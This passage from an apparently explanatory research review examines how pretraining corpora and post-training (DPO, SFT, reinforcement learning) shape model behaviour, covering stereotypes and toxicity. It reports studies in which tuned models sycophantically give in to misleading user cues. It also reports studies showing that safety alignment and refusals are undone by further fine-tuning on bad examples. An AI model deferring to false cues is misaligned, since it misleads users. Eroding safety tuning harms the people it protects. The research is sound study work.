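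The idea of a general shift has held up better. *MetaSteer* (2026) also describes DPO as approximately adding a fixed direction to a model's internal state, although the underlying equation is exact only for a choice between two next tokens, not for whole answers. If the description is roughly right, it helps explain why DPO's effects are easy to reverse, since subtracting that direction would cancel much of the shift.

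### The pull back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a more general reason why tuning might be fragile. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, they argue that language models are elastic, meaning that they are hard to move away from what they learned in pretraining and return to it quickly when trained further.

The argument treats training as data compression. A program can use a model's predictions to store text in fewer bits, because a token the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict text better is therefore the same as training it to compress text better.

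Now suppose that one model has to compress a huge pretraining corpus, a much smaller alignment dataset and a tiny set of new data. To keep the total number of bits low, it should protect the large corpus and sacrifice the small one. Ji and colleagues prove that, as the new data grows, compression of the alignment data worsens faster than compression of the corpus, by a factor of roughly

k = size of the pretraining corpus / size of the alignment dataset.

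They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. For Olmo 3, k is about 120 if we count the SFT examples as the alignment dataset.

The proof depends on strong assumptions. It treats the model as if it were trained on all three datasets together, whereas real post-training happens after pretraining and usually leaves out the pretraining corpus. The researchers also assume a particular statistical distribution for the data, which they call the theory's main weakness. Because k counts tokens regardless of what the model learns from them, it can't show whether removing 2 per cent of a corpus for toxicity would matter.

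Their first experiment tested resistance. They ran SFT on Llama models and saved three successive versions of each. They then trained earlier versions on answers written by later ones, and later versions on answers written by earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. The gap varied, with losses of 0.159 and 0.202 in one comparison but 0.1719 and 0.1721 in another. Answers from the earlier versions might also be easier to predict, which would lower the loss without any resistance. The experiment went back only to an earlier stage of SFT, not to the base model.

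The researchers tested reversion, which they call rebound, on two tasks, writing positive film reviews and giving safe answers. They trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 good examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 bad ones. Models trained on more good examples scored better at first, but their scores fell faster during training on the bad examples and ended up lower. The decline then slowed, which the researchers interpret as the model nearing its pretrained state and resisting further change.

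Rebound was stronger in larger models and after longer pretraining. In Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the initial drop was faster in the larger models. In TinyLlama, a small open model, it was faster in versions saved later in pretraining, after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. If this holds generally, alignment could become more fragile as developers scale up. But larger models also tend to learn faster from any data, so they may have been quickly learning the bad behaviour from the unsafe answers they were trained on, instead of returning to an old one.

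Further training on harmless data would separate these two possibilities, and most of the evidence is against a simple return to the base model's behavior. Tice and colleagues trained their post-trained models on another 1.9 million conversations of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Whatever their pretraining corpus, the models generally kept their post-training rates of misaligned choices instead of returning to their base models' rates. Hawkins and colleagues' toxicity results don't fit a simple return either, since one Gemma model ended up well above its base model's rate. In the refusal experiments by Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, the models with the longest pretraining kept the most refusals, the opposite of what Ji and colleagues' results would suggest.

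A model may keep traces of earlier training even when its behaviour returns to its old level. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models that had been trained on positive film reviews and then in the other direction until their scores matched the base model's. They still predicted the positive reviews better than the base model did, with an average log-probability per token of about −2.88 against −3.00. They also relearned the positive style faster if the first round of training had been longer. A pull towards pretraining can't by itself explain these traces. Later training can therefore hide what alignment taught as well as what pretraining taught.

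The content of the new data matters as well as its quantity. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found that examples very different from what the aligned model would have written cause most of the reversion. The theory treats all new data alike, so it can't explain why one dataset of 1,000 examples would damage refusals and another of the same size wouldn't.

### How reinforcement learning can amplify a small difference

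Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often uses a very small KL penalty or none, and the odds formula then stops being useful. With β at zero, all mixtures of the highest-scoring answers are equally good, so the outcome depends on the path training takes.

Geodesic analysed this case with a toy model that chooses among a few actions. Each action has a score, and a higher score makes it more probable. At each step, training changes the score of action i in proportion to

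p(i) × [r(i) − average reward].

An action gains more if it is better than average, but also if the model already takes it often. Suppose that actions a and b are both correct and earn the same reward r, while a third action is wrong. The logarithm of the odds between a and b then grows at a rate proportional to

[p(a) − p(b)] × [r − average reward].

This is positive as long as a is more common than b and the model still makes some mistakes, so the gap between the two actions widens.

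For example, suppose a model starts with a at 20 per cent, b at 10 per cent and the wrong action at 70 per cent. When the wrong action has fallen to 1 per cent, a is at about 92 per cent and b at 7 per cent. A second model that starts with the shares of a and b swapped ends with them swapped too, so a corpus effect of 10 points on the use of a has grown to about 86 points. Under the odds formula, a would have stayed twice as common as b in the first model and half as common in the second, and the gap would have grown to 33 points. It would have grown because both models now give a correct answer nearly every time, but the odds ratio would have stayed the same.

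Other theoretical work supports this account of the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse onto one outcome to reward maximisation itself, and finds that the penalty only counteracts it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with unreliable rewards and finds that the share of bad behaviour goes to zero or one without a penalty, but settles in between with a penalty, at a level that depends partly on the starting model.

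Chance also matters more without a penalty. Geodesic simulated training with small batches, starting from equal shares of a and b, and a came to dominate in some runs and b in others. A large difference between two models after reinforcement learning could therefore come from a few early samples rather than from their corpora. Geodesic stresses that its toy models don't prove that language models behave this way.

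The closest experimental evidence comes from *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text, mixed with up to three sets of worked problems. Each set had a recognisable format, so they could tell which one a model was imitating. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written in two different styles of code, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary language. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

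A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three datasets first used a mixture of formats. Within one pass through the problems, it used the TinyGSM format almost exclusively, and its accuracy rose most during that switch. A KL penalty ten times as large preserved some answers in ordinary language, with about the same final accuracy. This agrees with the theory, in which a larger β keeps the tuned model closer to its starting mixture.

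A more direct example of amplification of a corpus effect comes from two models whose corpora differed only in how often they repeated OpenMathInstruct1. With four repeats, the base model used the OpenMathInstruct1 format 62 per cent of the time and the TinyGSM format 28 per cent, and reinforcement learning made it switch to TinyGSM. With eight repeats, the base model used a similar mixture, but reinforcement learning made it switch to OpenMathInstruct1. The second model ended up less accurate, even though its TinyGSM answers had been the more accurate ones at the start. The base models hardly differed in their choice of format, but after tuning they differed almost completely. Chance early in training could also have led two such similar models to different formats, so establishing the cause would require repeating the experiment several times.

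The most common or most accurate format did not always win. A model with a billion parameters switched to ordinary language, although this was its rarest format at the start and TinyGSM was more accurate. The toy model can't produce that result because it gives each action a fixed reward. A real model can get better at using a format as it trains, and the larger model may have had more room to improve in ordinary language.

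The training algorithm mattered too. GRPO, another common reinforcement learning method, also led to one dominant format. Expert iteration, in which the researchers repeatedly fine-tuned the base model on its own correct answers, shifted the mix of formats only slightly. Each round restarted from the base model, which may have given a format's small advantage less chance to build up.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) show that a model can keep using more than one style. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model two ways to solve arithmetic puzzles, working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. After SFT, the model used the two methods at random. Reinforcement learning then taught it to match the method to the puzzle, and accuracy on harder puzzles rose above 95 per cent. Models that had learned only one method levelled off at about 50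 or 60 per cent, and none developed the other method. When 90 per cent of the puzzles suited the forward method, the model used it about 90 per cent of the time, which would look like amplification to someone who counted only how often each method was used.

These experiments concern ways of solving mathematics problems, not values or toxicity. The format affects whether an answer is right, so the reward acts on it directly, but a model's rudeness or honesty may not affect a mathematics reward at all. The toy model suggests that such a trait could still grow if it happened to accompany successful answers, but Geodesic lists this as an experiment for others to try. OpenAI's test of documents about AI conduct showed no sign of runaway growth, since only small differences between models remained after reinforcement learning.

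### Dispositions that base models barely show

In all these accounts, tuning works on something the base model already does. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a fault that most base models seldom show, giving in to misleading cues. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably C, worked examples with wrong answers, or a fake earlier reply in which the assistant had already chosen a wrong option. They counted a model as giving in if it answered correctly without the cue but chose the suggested wrong answer with it.

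The researchers compared base and tuned versions of five models on seven kinds of cue. The table shows how often each model followed the cue, as a share of the cases where it either followed the cue or kept its correct answer.

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% | 46.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.6% | 31.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.6% | 49.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7.6% | 64.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.4% | 23.6% |

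Gupta and colleagues compare the number of cases rather than rates, which makes the contrast larger. Llama's base version gave in 11 times and its tuned version 5,953 times. But the base version initially answered far fewer questions correctly, so rates are a fairer comparison. The rates still differ enormously between the base and tuned versions of four of the five models.

The researchers also looked for signs of this tendency inside the base models. In each tuned model, they found a direction in the activations that separates the cases where the model gave in from those where it resisted. Subtracting this direction corrected 7 to 20 per cent of the errors the cues had caused, so the direction affects the answers. They then fed the same prompts to each base model and tested whether its activations separated the same two groups.

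In the four models other than Qwen, they did so only weakly. The cue improved the separation by 1 to 9 points of AUC, compared with 20 to 31 points above chance in the tuned models. The researchers conclude that tuning made the signal three to five times as strong. That figure is approximate because only the base-model score subtracts the separation possible from the questions alone. The base and tuned directions were nearly at right angles, with average cosines of 0.04 to 0.10, so tuning seems to have created a largely new direction and not just strengthened an old one.

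In OLMo 2, whose developers released a version from every training stage, most of the change happened during SFT. The rate of giving in, counted slightly differently from the one in the table, rose from 5.3 per cent in the base model to 57.7 per cent after SFT. The internal direction after SFT was also already close to the final one. So preference training and reinforcement learning did not create the fault, at least in this model.

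Qwen is an exception, because its base version gave in more often than its tuned one. Its developers had used earlier tuned models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it, so the base model may have picked up an assistant's habits from that data. This comparison can't show whether that happened, but a base model trained on such data isn't necessarily free of the effects of post-training.

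The study covers only one-letter answers given without reasoning. In a pilot test that let the models reason first, the internal direction was much weaker and mostly different. The study also had no pairs of models with different pretraining corpora, so it can't show whether pretraining text affects how readily a tuned model gives in.

Such an effect is possible even when the behaviour is rare in the base model. Tuning multiplied the Llama model's odds of giving in by about 250. Suppose that two corpora produced base models that gave in 0.3 and 0.6 per cent of the time, and that tuning multiplied the odds of both by 250. Their rates would rise to 43 and 60 per cent, so the gap would grow from 0.3 points to 17 with no change in the odds ratio. Detecting the gap reliably would take about 9,000 prompts per model before tuning and about 150 afterwards. These figures assume that SFT multiplies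 both models' odds equally, which it may not.

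## What word counts in a corpus predict about an aligned model

Counting the words in a corpus takes much less compute than pretraining models to compare corpora. If the counts predicted how a finished assistant behaves, a developer could judge a corpus before training anything on it. Most of the evidence comes from studies of social stereotypes, where researchers can count how often a corpus links a group with a trait and then test whether a model makes the same link.

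### Women and men in 220 occupations

*How far can bias go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared the gender words that surround 220 occupations in a corpus with those in text written by models trained on it. The corpus was Dolma, an open collection of about 3 trillion tokens. The models were three versions of OLMo 7B: the base model, one after SFT, and one after both SFT and DPO. For each occupation, the researchers retrieved 100,000 documents from Dolma and looked for sentences that mentioned it with words such as "she", "himself" or "husband". They discarded texts that mentioned both genders or neither.

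Women had the larger share in only 28 of the 220 occupations. The highest share was 85 per cent, for homemakers.

The researchers used two scores to compare the models with the corpus. Amplification is the average, over all occupations, of

women's share in the model's text − women's share in the corpus.

The stereotype score is the average across occupations of |share − 0.5|, the distance of women's share from an even split. It is 0 if every occupation is evenly split and 0.5 if every occupation is entirely one gender.

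| | Dolma | Base model | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification, in percentage points | – | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |
| Stereotype score, all occupations | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Stereotype score, construction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Stereotype score, healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Correlation with Dolma across occupations | – | strong | moderate | moderate |

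Women were underrepresented in the corpus and even more so in the base model's output, but they appeared more often in the tuned models' output than in the corpus. The stereotype score does not show this change of direction. It is 0.25 for both Dolma and the final model, although most occupations lean towards men in Dolma and towards women in the final model.

The increase was also very uneven. Women's share was higher in the final model than in Dolma by 52 percentage points in the sciences and 51 in architecture and engineering, but by only 10 in construction and 7 in installation and repair. Jobs that the corpus associates with men therefore still had relatively few women. The corpus counts partly predicted which occupations would have more women than others, but they predicted the wrong majority gender in most occupations.

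A correlation can't detect that kind of error. If tuning added exactly 20 points to women's share in every occupation, the correlation with the corpus would not change. A study that reports only this correlation may therefore miss the change users would notice most.

Some of the change may come from the prompts. The base model continued unfinished sentences, such as one about a nurse's typical day, while the tuned models received instructions, such as to describe a specific person who works as a nurse. Within each model, prompt type and sampling settings together explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in women's share, so a few odd prompts probably didn't cause the result. But the base and tuned models had no prompts in common, and a model may write about women more often when asked to invent a person than when continuing a sentence.

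The study also used only one corpus, so it did not measure the effect of changing the corpus. The stereotypes in the tuned models could have come partly from the tuning data, which Thaler and colleagues did not analyse.

### Pointwise mutual information

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tracked stereotypes across more than 780 checkpoints (saved versions) of various models. They used pairs of sentences that differ in a word or phrase, so that one matches a stereotype and the other contradicts it. The pairs came from two datasets, CrowS-Pairs (1,677 pairs) and StereoSet (2,106 pairs). The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, after adjusting for length.

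To measure the same associations in the corpus, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))].

Here P(u) and P(v) are the frequencies of the two words, and P(u, v) is the frequency with which v occurs within 40 words of u.

One of the sentence pairs describes Italy as full of either lazy or diligent people. Suppose that a corpus of a million words contains "Italy" 1,000 times, "lazy" 500 times and "diligent" 250 times, and that "lazy" occurs near "Italy" 40 times and "diligent" 10 times. Leaving out a small correction for zero counts, the PMI with "Italy" is

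- log₂[40 × 1,000,000 / (1,000 × 500)] = 6.3 for "lazy"
- log₂[10 × 1,000,000 / (1,000 × 250)] = 5.3 for "diligent".

"Lazy" occurs near "Italy" four times as often as "diligent" does, but it is also twice as common overall, so its association with Italy is only twice as strong, a difference of 1 on this scale. The difference is more informative than either value alone, because a wider window raises both values by about the same amount.

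Yahia and colleagues then tested whether a model was more likely to prefer the stereotyped sentence when the corpus favoured it by a larger PMI difference. They used a partial rank correlation, which meant ranking the sentence pairs on both measures, removing the part of each ranking that word frequency and sentence length could predict, and correlating what was left.

In OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, the correlation was absent before training and consistently significant from step 2,000 on, for both sets of sentences. In OLMo 2, it rose sharply early in pretraining, then stayed relatively stable through midtraining, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. In the two base models, the correlation was positive for most types of bias, so no single type produced the overall result.

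Corpus associations therefore help predict which stereotypes a model will favour, even after post-training. This correlation compares sentences within one model, so it does not predict which of two corpora will produce the more biased model.

### The same total, with changes underneath

OLMo 2 1B's bias scores on CrowS-Pairs also changed little after pretraining. The table shows the overall score and the scores for five of the categories, with the number of sentence pairs in each.

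| Stage | All (1,677) | Gender (320) | Nationality (216) | Race (508) | Religion (111) | Sexual orientation (93) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% | 56.9% | 38.4% | 52.6% | 20.7% | 28.0% |
| After 0.5% of pretraining | 54.9% | 59.7% | 46.3% | 55.5% | 34.2% | 40.9% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% | 64.7% | 53.2% | 59.4% | 43.2% | 44.1% |
| End of midtraining | 59.7% | 62.2% | 53.2% | 60.0% | 43.2% | 48.4% |
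| After SFT | 59.1% | 64.7% | 56.5% | 56.7% | 41.4% | 40.9% |
| After DPO | 59.9% | 65.9% | 57.9% | 56.3% | 43.2% | 41.9% |
| Final model | 59.7% | 65.6% | 57.9% | 56.3% | 44.1% | 40.9% |

The overall score was the same after midtraining as in the final model, but only because changes in different categories cancelled out. Post-training raised the scores for gender and nationality by 3 to 5 points and lowered the score for race by about 4. The largest change, in sexual orientation, came from only seven of the 93 pairs.

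A model's change from its untrained score is more informative than its distance from 50 per cent, the score that should indicate no preference. On religion, the untrained model scored 21 per cent. It had learned nothing about any religion, so the sentences themselves must have produced that result, perhaps through differences in length or wording. Training then moved the score 23 points in the stereotyped direction, to 44 per cent, which would look like a slight preference for sentences that contradict stereotypes if compared only with 50.

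These stable scores seem to conflict with the large shift that Thaler and colleagues found after tuning, but the models, stereotypes and tests all differ. Thaler and colleagues counted what the models wrote, while CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities a model assigns to two fixed sentences that it might never write. SFT and DPO could change whom an assistant describes when asked to invent an engineer without much changing which of two given sentences it rates as more probable.

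Yahia and colleagues also tested the models on multiple-choice questions. The two smaller OLMo 2 models strongly favoured particular answer letters, even after post-training, which can make a biased model look neutral. The evidence for stability therefore comes mostly from sentence probabilities and provides little information about the text users would read.

### Twenty-five corpora and ten seeds

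Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 base models from the DataDecide project. Each has a billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens, but their training data differ in sources, quality filters or mixture.

The effects were small. Scores ranged from 52.0 to 59.8 per cent on CrowS-Pairs and from 59.4 to 63.7 per cent on StereoSet. To see how much of this variation could be chance, the researchers also tested ten 410-million-parameter Pythia models trained on the same corpus with different random seeds.

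| | CrowS-Pairs: range | CrowS-Pairs: standard deviation | StereoSet: range | StereoSet: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 corpora, one run each | 7.8 points | 1.77 | 4.3 points | 1.14 |
| One corpus, ten seeds | 3.9 points | 1.21 | 2.9 points | 0.84 |

If seeds matter as much in the DataDecide models as in the smaller Pythia models, chance accounts for about half of the variance between corpora. Chance matters even more within individual categories. The score for physical appearance, which depends on only 72 sentence pairs, varied by 19 points between seeds. Removing any one source from Dolma raised that score, but a baseline that was low by chance could explain all of these increases.

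Replacing more of Dolma with DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web corpus, affected results on the two tests differently, as the table shows.

| Share of DCLM-Baseline | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.17% | 60.97% |
| 25% | 57.66% | 61.82% |
| 50% | 58.56% | 61.40% |
| 75% | 58.62% | 63.49% |
| 100% | 59.15% | 61.92% |

The CrowS-Pairs score rose at every step, but the StereoSet score peaked at 75 per cent. From the scores for the two pure corpora, a developer could have predicted the mixtures' scores fairly well on CrowS-Pairs but not on StereoSet.

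Quality filters were no more consistent. Keeping only the 10 per cent of documents that one classifier ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points on one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 on another. The difference between two runs on the same corpus has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points (1.21 × √2), so neither change is strong evidence of an effect, especially given how many comparisons were made.

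One filter, a classifier for educational value, had a much clearer effect. When it kept only the top 3 per cent of DCLM-Baseline, the CrowS-Pairs score fell from 59.2 to 52.0 per cent, more than four times that standard deviation, and the StereoSet score fell by 2 points. The filter wasn't designed to remove stereotypes, so a count of stereotyped or offensive words might not have singled it out. None of the 25 models in this comparison went through post-training, so it's unknown whether even this effect would appear in an assistant.

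### Moving activations between base and tuned models

Yahia and colleagues also looked for changes inside the models, using a method called activation patching. They first run a sentence pair normally and record how strongly the model prefers the stereotyped version. They then add random noise to the word for the group, which weakens the preference. Finally, they repeat the noisy run but restore the original activation at one position in one layer. The result is the share of the preference that returns:

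(preference after restoring − noisy preference) / (original preference − noisy preference).

A value of 1 means that restoring that one activation brings back the whole preference. In cross-model patching, the activation comes from a different model. The researchers moved activations from base models into their tuned versions and vice versa, using OLMo 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

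The transplanted activations restored the preference almost exactly as well as the model's own. At the group word in the first layer, the share restored differed by at most 0.024, and none of the 18 differences was distinguishable from zero. The researchers conclude that post-training preserves the representations of bias that a model acquires in pretraining.

That comparison is not very demanding. A first-layer activation still mostly encodes the word itself, which tuning probably changes little. The base and tuned models also had nearly identical weights, with a median cosine similarity of at least 0.987. Similar results from later layers are better evidence, but patching shows only that two models can use the same information. They may still use it differently when answering a user.

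Tuning changed the strength of the preference more than its location. Across three kinds of stereotype in three model families, three of the nine changes were larger than chance would readily explain, and all were increases. Preference for gender stereotypes rose 8 per cent in OLMo 2, and preference for profession stereotypes rose 14 per cent in OLMo 2 and 10 per cent in Qwen 2.5.

Choosing the wrong base model can easily spoil a comparison like this. The researchers found that the weights of the released OLMo 2 1B base model had almost no similarity to those of the released assistant. The assistant closely matched a different checkpoint from the end of midtraining, so they used that one instead. Anyone comparing the two released models would have mistaken differences between separate versions for effects of tuning.

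Yahia and colleagues' results don't establish their claim that reducing bias effectively requires changing pretraining rather than relying on post-training. They studied general-purpose post-training, so its small effect doesn't show what training aimed at stereotypes could do. Most of the changes to pretraining data that they tested also had small effects.

### Changing the pronouns

A correlation between corpus and model can't show that the counted words caused the model's behaviour, because a corpus with more of one word also differs in many other ways. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) changed the words directly in *Pythia*. They returned four models to a point 21 billion tokens before the end of pretraining and repeated the last 7 per cent of training on the same text in the same order, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters,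 they also repeated the last 21 per cent this way.

Changing the pronoun frequencies in the training data lowered measured gender bias at every model size, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with very little loss in the ability to predict ordinary text. On WinoBias, which tests whether a model links pronouns to stereotyped occupations, the largest model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. Nothing else in the data differed, so this is good evidence that pronoun frequencies affect a base model's associations.

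It's less clear what the models learned. After billions of tokens with almost no masculine pronouns, a model may be more likely to predict "she" whatever the job. It would match the stereotype for nurses and contradict it for mechanics, and its score on a balanced test would move towards 50 per cent without any change in how it distinguishes the two jobs. That can't fully explain why the largest model's preference reversed, but it could explain part of the improvement.

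The experiment also did not test assistants, since none of the models went through post-training. The altered text came last, and it might have had less effect earlier in training, just as the safety text protected refusals only when it came last.

Word counts may be a better guide to a model's knowledge than to its dispositions. Biderman and colleagues also compared accuracy on trivia questions with how often the people and things in each question appeared in the training text. After about 45 per cent of training, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to answer questions about common subjects more accurately than questions about rare ones. This relationship was largely absent in smaller models trained on the same text, so even for facts, word counts can be of little use for some models.

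### Discussing harm and promoting it

A hit rate, the share of documents that contain a listed word or that a classifier flags, is less informative than the associations in these studies. PMI measures how strongly a group is associated with a particular trait, adjusting for how common both words are. A hit rate measures only how often something in a document triggers the word list or classifier, so a page that uses a slur to attack someone counts the same as a page that explains the slur's history.

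In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) divided web pages on harmful subjects into two classes. Toxic pages promote or commit the harm, such as a guide to fraud or a page that romanticises suicide. Topical pages discuss it without promoting it, such as news reports, medical advice or an academic article on conspiracy theories. They used GPT-4o to classify a million pages each from Common Crawl, which is largely unfiltered, and from C4 and FineWeb, which are filtered collections of web text.

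| Source | Toxic | Topical | Both classes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 8.9% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 14.5% |

The last column adds the two classes, so it slightly overstates the total if some pages belong to both. A detector that responded only to subject matter would rate C4 as worse than Common Crawl, although C4 has only half the share of toxic pages. C4's filters had removed shopping sites and other low-quality pages, which left proportionally more news, health and law.

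A word list can flag far more text than is toxic. The list that Longpre and colleagues applied to C4 removed 21 per cent of its documents. If about 4 per cent of C4 was toxic by Mendu and colleagues' definition, as in Common Crawl, at least four-fifths of the removed documents were not toxic. The two studies used different samples and definitions, so this is only a rough estimate.

The distinction is difficult even for a careful classifier. On 491 pages labelled by two experts, the GPT-4o prompt found 79 per cent of the toxic pages, and 87 per cent of the pages it flagged were toxic. It did worst on ideological harm and on hate and violence, partly because it confused reports of hateful acts with hateful writing. Perspective found only 51 per cent of the toxic pages, and 80 per cent of the pages it flagged were toxic.

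Those accuracy figures look better than they would on ordinary web pages, because the researchers chose the test pages to include many harmful ones. When toxic pages are rare, false alarms make up more of the hits. If p is the share of toxic documents, r the share of them that the detector finds and f the share of other documents that it wrongly flags, then

hit rate = r × p + f × (1 − p).

Suppose a detector finds 51 per cent of toxic documents and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. In a corpus where 3 per cent of documents are toxic, it flags 3.5 per cent of all documents, and more than half of those are false alarms. If a developer removes half of the toxic documents, the flagged share falls by only about a fifth, to 2.7 per cent.

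Harmless writing by or about minorities is especially likely to be wrongly flagged as abusive, so a corpus with a lower hit rate may contain less abuse, less text about the people who suffer it, or both.

Toxic text and topical text (serious discussion of harmful subjects) may also teach a model different things. Mendu and colleagues had six base models continue extracts from web pages, then used a classifier to judge each opening and continuation together. The classifier labelled the combined text toxic 76 per cent of the time when the opening was toxic, 12 per cent when it was topical and 10 per cent when it was safe. The 76 per cent partly reflects the toxic openings themselves. But topical openings led to toxic text only slightly more often than safe ones, so serious discussion of a harmful subject doesn't seem to prompt much abuse. The test doesn't show whether training on such discussions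 makes a model less likely to write abuse.

A hit rate also doesn't show which documents influence the model most. It counts every flagged document once, whether it is a short insult that appears thousands of times elsewhere or a long text that teaches the model something new. In the filtering experiments on C4, removing the documents with the highest toxicity scores barely changed how often the model wrote toxic text. Influence functions are one way to look for influential documents. They estimate how a model would change without a particular training example. Biderman and colleagues suggest combining them with Pythia's complete record of training data to study bias. The surest method is still to remove a group of documents, retrain the model and measure the difference.

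### What a hit rate can support

The safest use of a hit rate is to estimate how much text a filter would remove. If a classifier flags 8 per cent of documents at a given threshold, a filter with that threshold will discard those documents. Estimating how much of the discarded text is toxic requires reading a random sample of the flagged documents. Reading a random sample of the unflagged ones would show how much toxic text the classifier misses.

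If a detector flags a much smaller share of one corpus than of an otherwise similar one, there is reason to expect a base model trained on the first to write less toxic text and to be somewhat worse at recognizing toxicity. When the difference is large, the evidence supports the direction of these effects but not their size. It doesn't support comparing unrelated corpora, such as books and forum posts, even if the same detector flags the same share of both.

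After SFT or DPO, it is uncertain even whether more toxic pretraining text makes a model more or less toxic. After DPO, the models pretrained with 4chan text were less toxic than the model without it, so a forecast based on the amount of toxic text would have ranked them in the wrong order. The hit rate is more useful here as a warning that a model may be worse at recognizing toxicity, because fine-tuning on toxicity labels did not fully make up for heavy filtering.

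Word counts predict a model's behavior even less well after further training. Whether text about harm helped preserve refusals depended on when the model saw it, and word counts for the whole corpus don't record that timing. The type of text also mattered more than its vocabulary, since the text with more explicit refusal wording gave little lasting protection.

A developer also cannot infer a corpus's hit rate from a well-behaved assistant. The tuned Llama 2 models wrote almost no toxic text when tested, even though Meta had left such text in their pretraining corpus.

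### Turning a count into a forecast

To predict a finished model's behaviour from a hit rate, researchers would have to measure how the two are related. They would need to pretrain two or more models on the same number of tokens, varying the amount of flagged text. They should also remove the same amount of randomly chosen text from one corpus, to separate the effect of removing toxic text from the effect of removing any text. They should remove only pages that discuss toxic subjects without being abusive from another, to test whether discussion and abuse have different effects.

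More than two levels are necessary, because neither the 4chan experiment nor the StereoSet results for mixed corpora followed a straight line. Each level also needs several seeds. Given the variation that Yahia and colleagues found on CrowS-Pairs, it would take about seven runs per corpus for a 2-point difference between two corpora to be three times its standard error. With one run each, the difference would have to be about 5 points to reach that threshold.

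Every model should then go through identical post-training, with separate tests of toxic generation and recognition before and after each stage. At least some prompts should stay the same throughout. Otherwise a change in the test could look like an effect of tuning, as it might have in the study of occupations. The tests should also use a different classifier from the one that produced the hit rate, so that the same classification errors in both measurements don't look like a successful forecast.

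The last step is to predict the scores of models whose corpora were not used to estimate the relationship, before those models are tested. A formula that fits ten corpora may fail on an eleventh, particularly if that corpus comes from a different kind of source or a new developer uses different tuning data.

Researchers could test some of this without new pretraining, because the 25 DataDecide base models already exist and share an architecture and training budget. They could measure each corpus's hit rate, give every model the same SFT and DPO, and check whether the hit rates predict toxic generation or recognition at any stage. The corpora differ in much more than toxic text, so a correlation wouldn't prove that the flagged documents caused the difference. But if hit rates predicted neither outcome across these closely matched models, researchers would have little reason to rely on them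 for commercial assistants, whose corpora and post-training differ far more.
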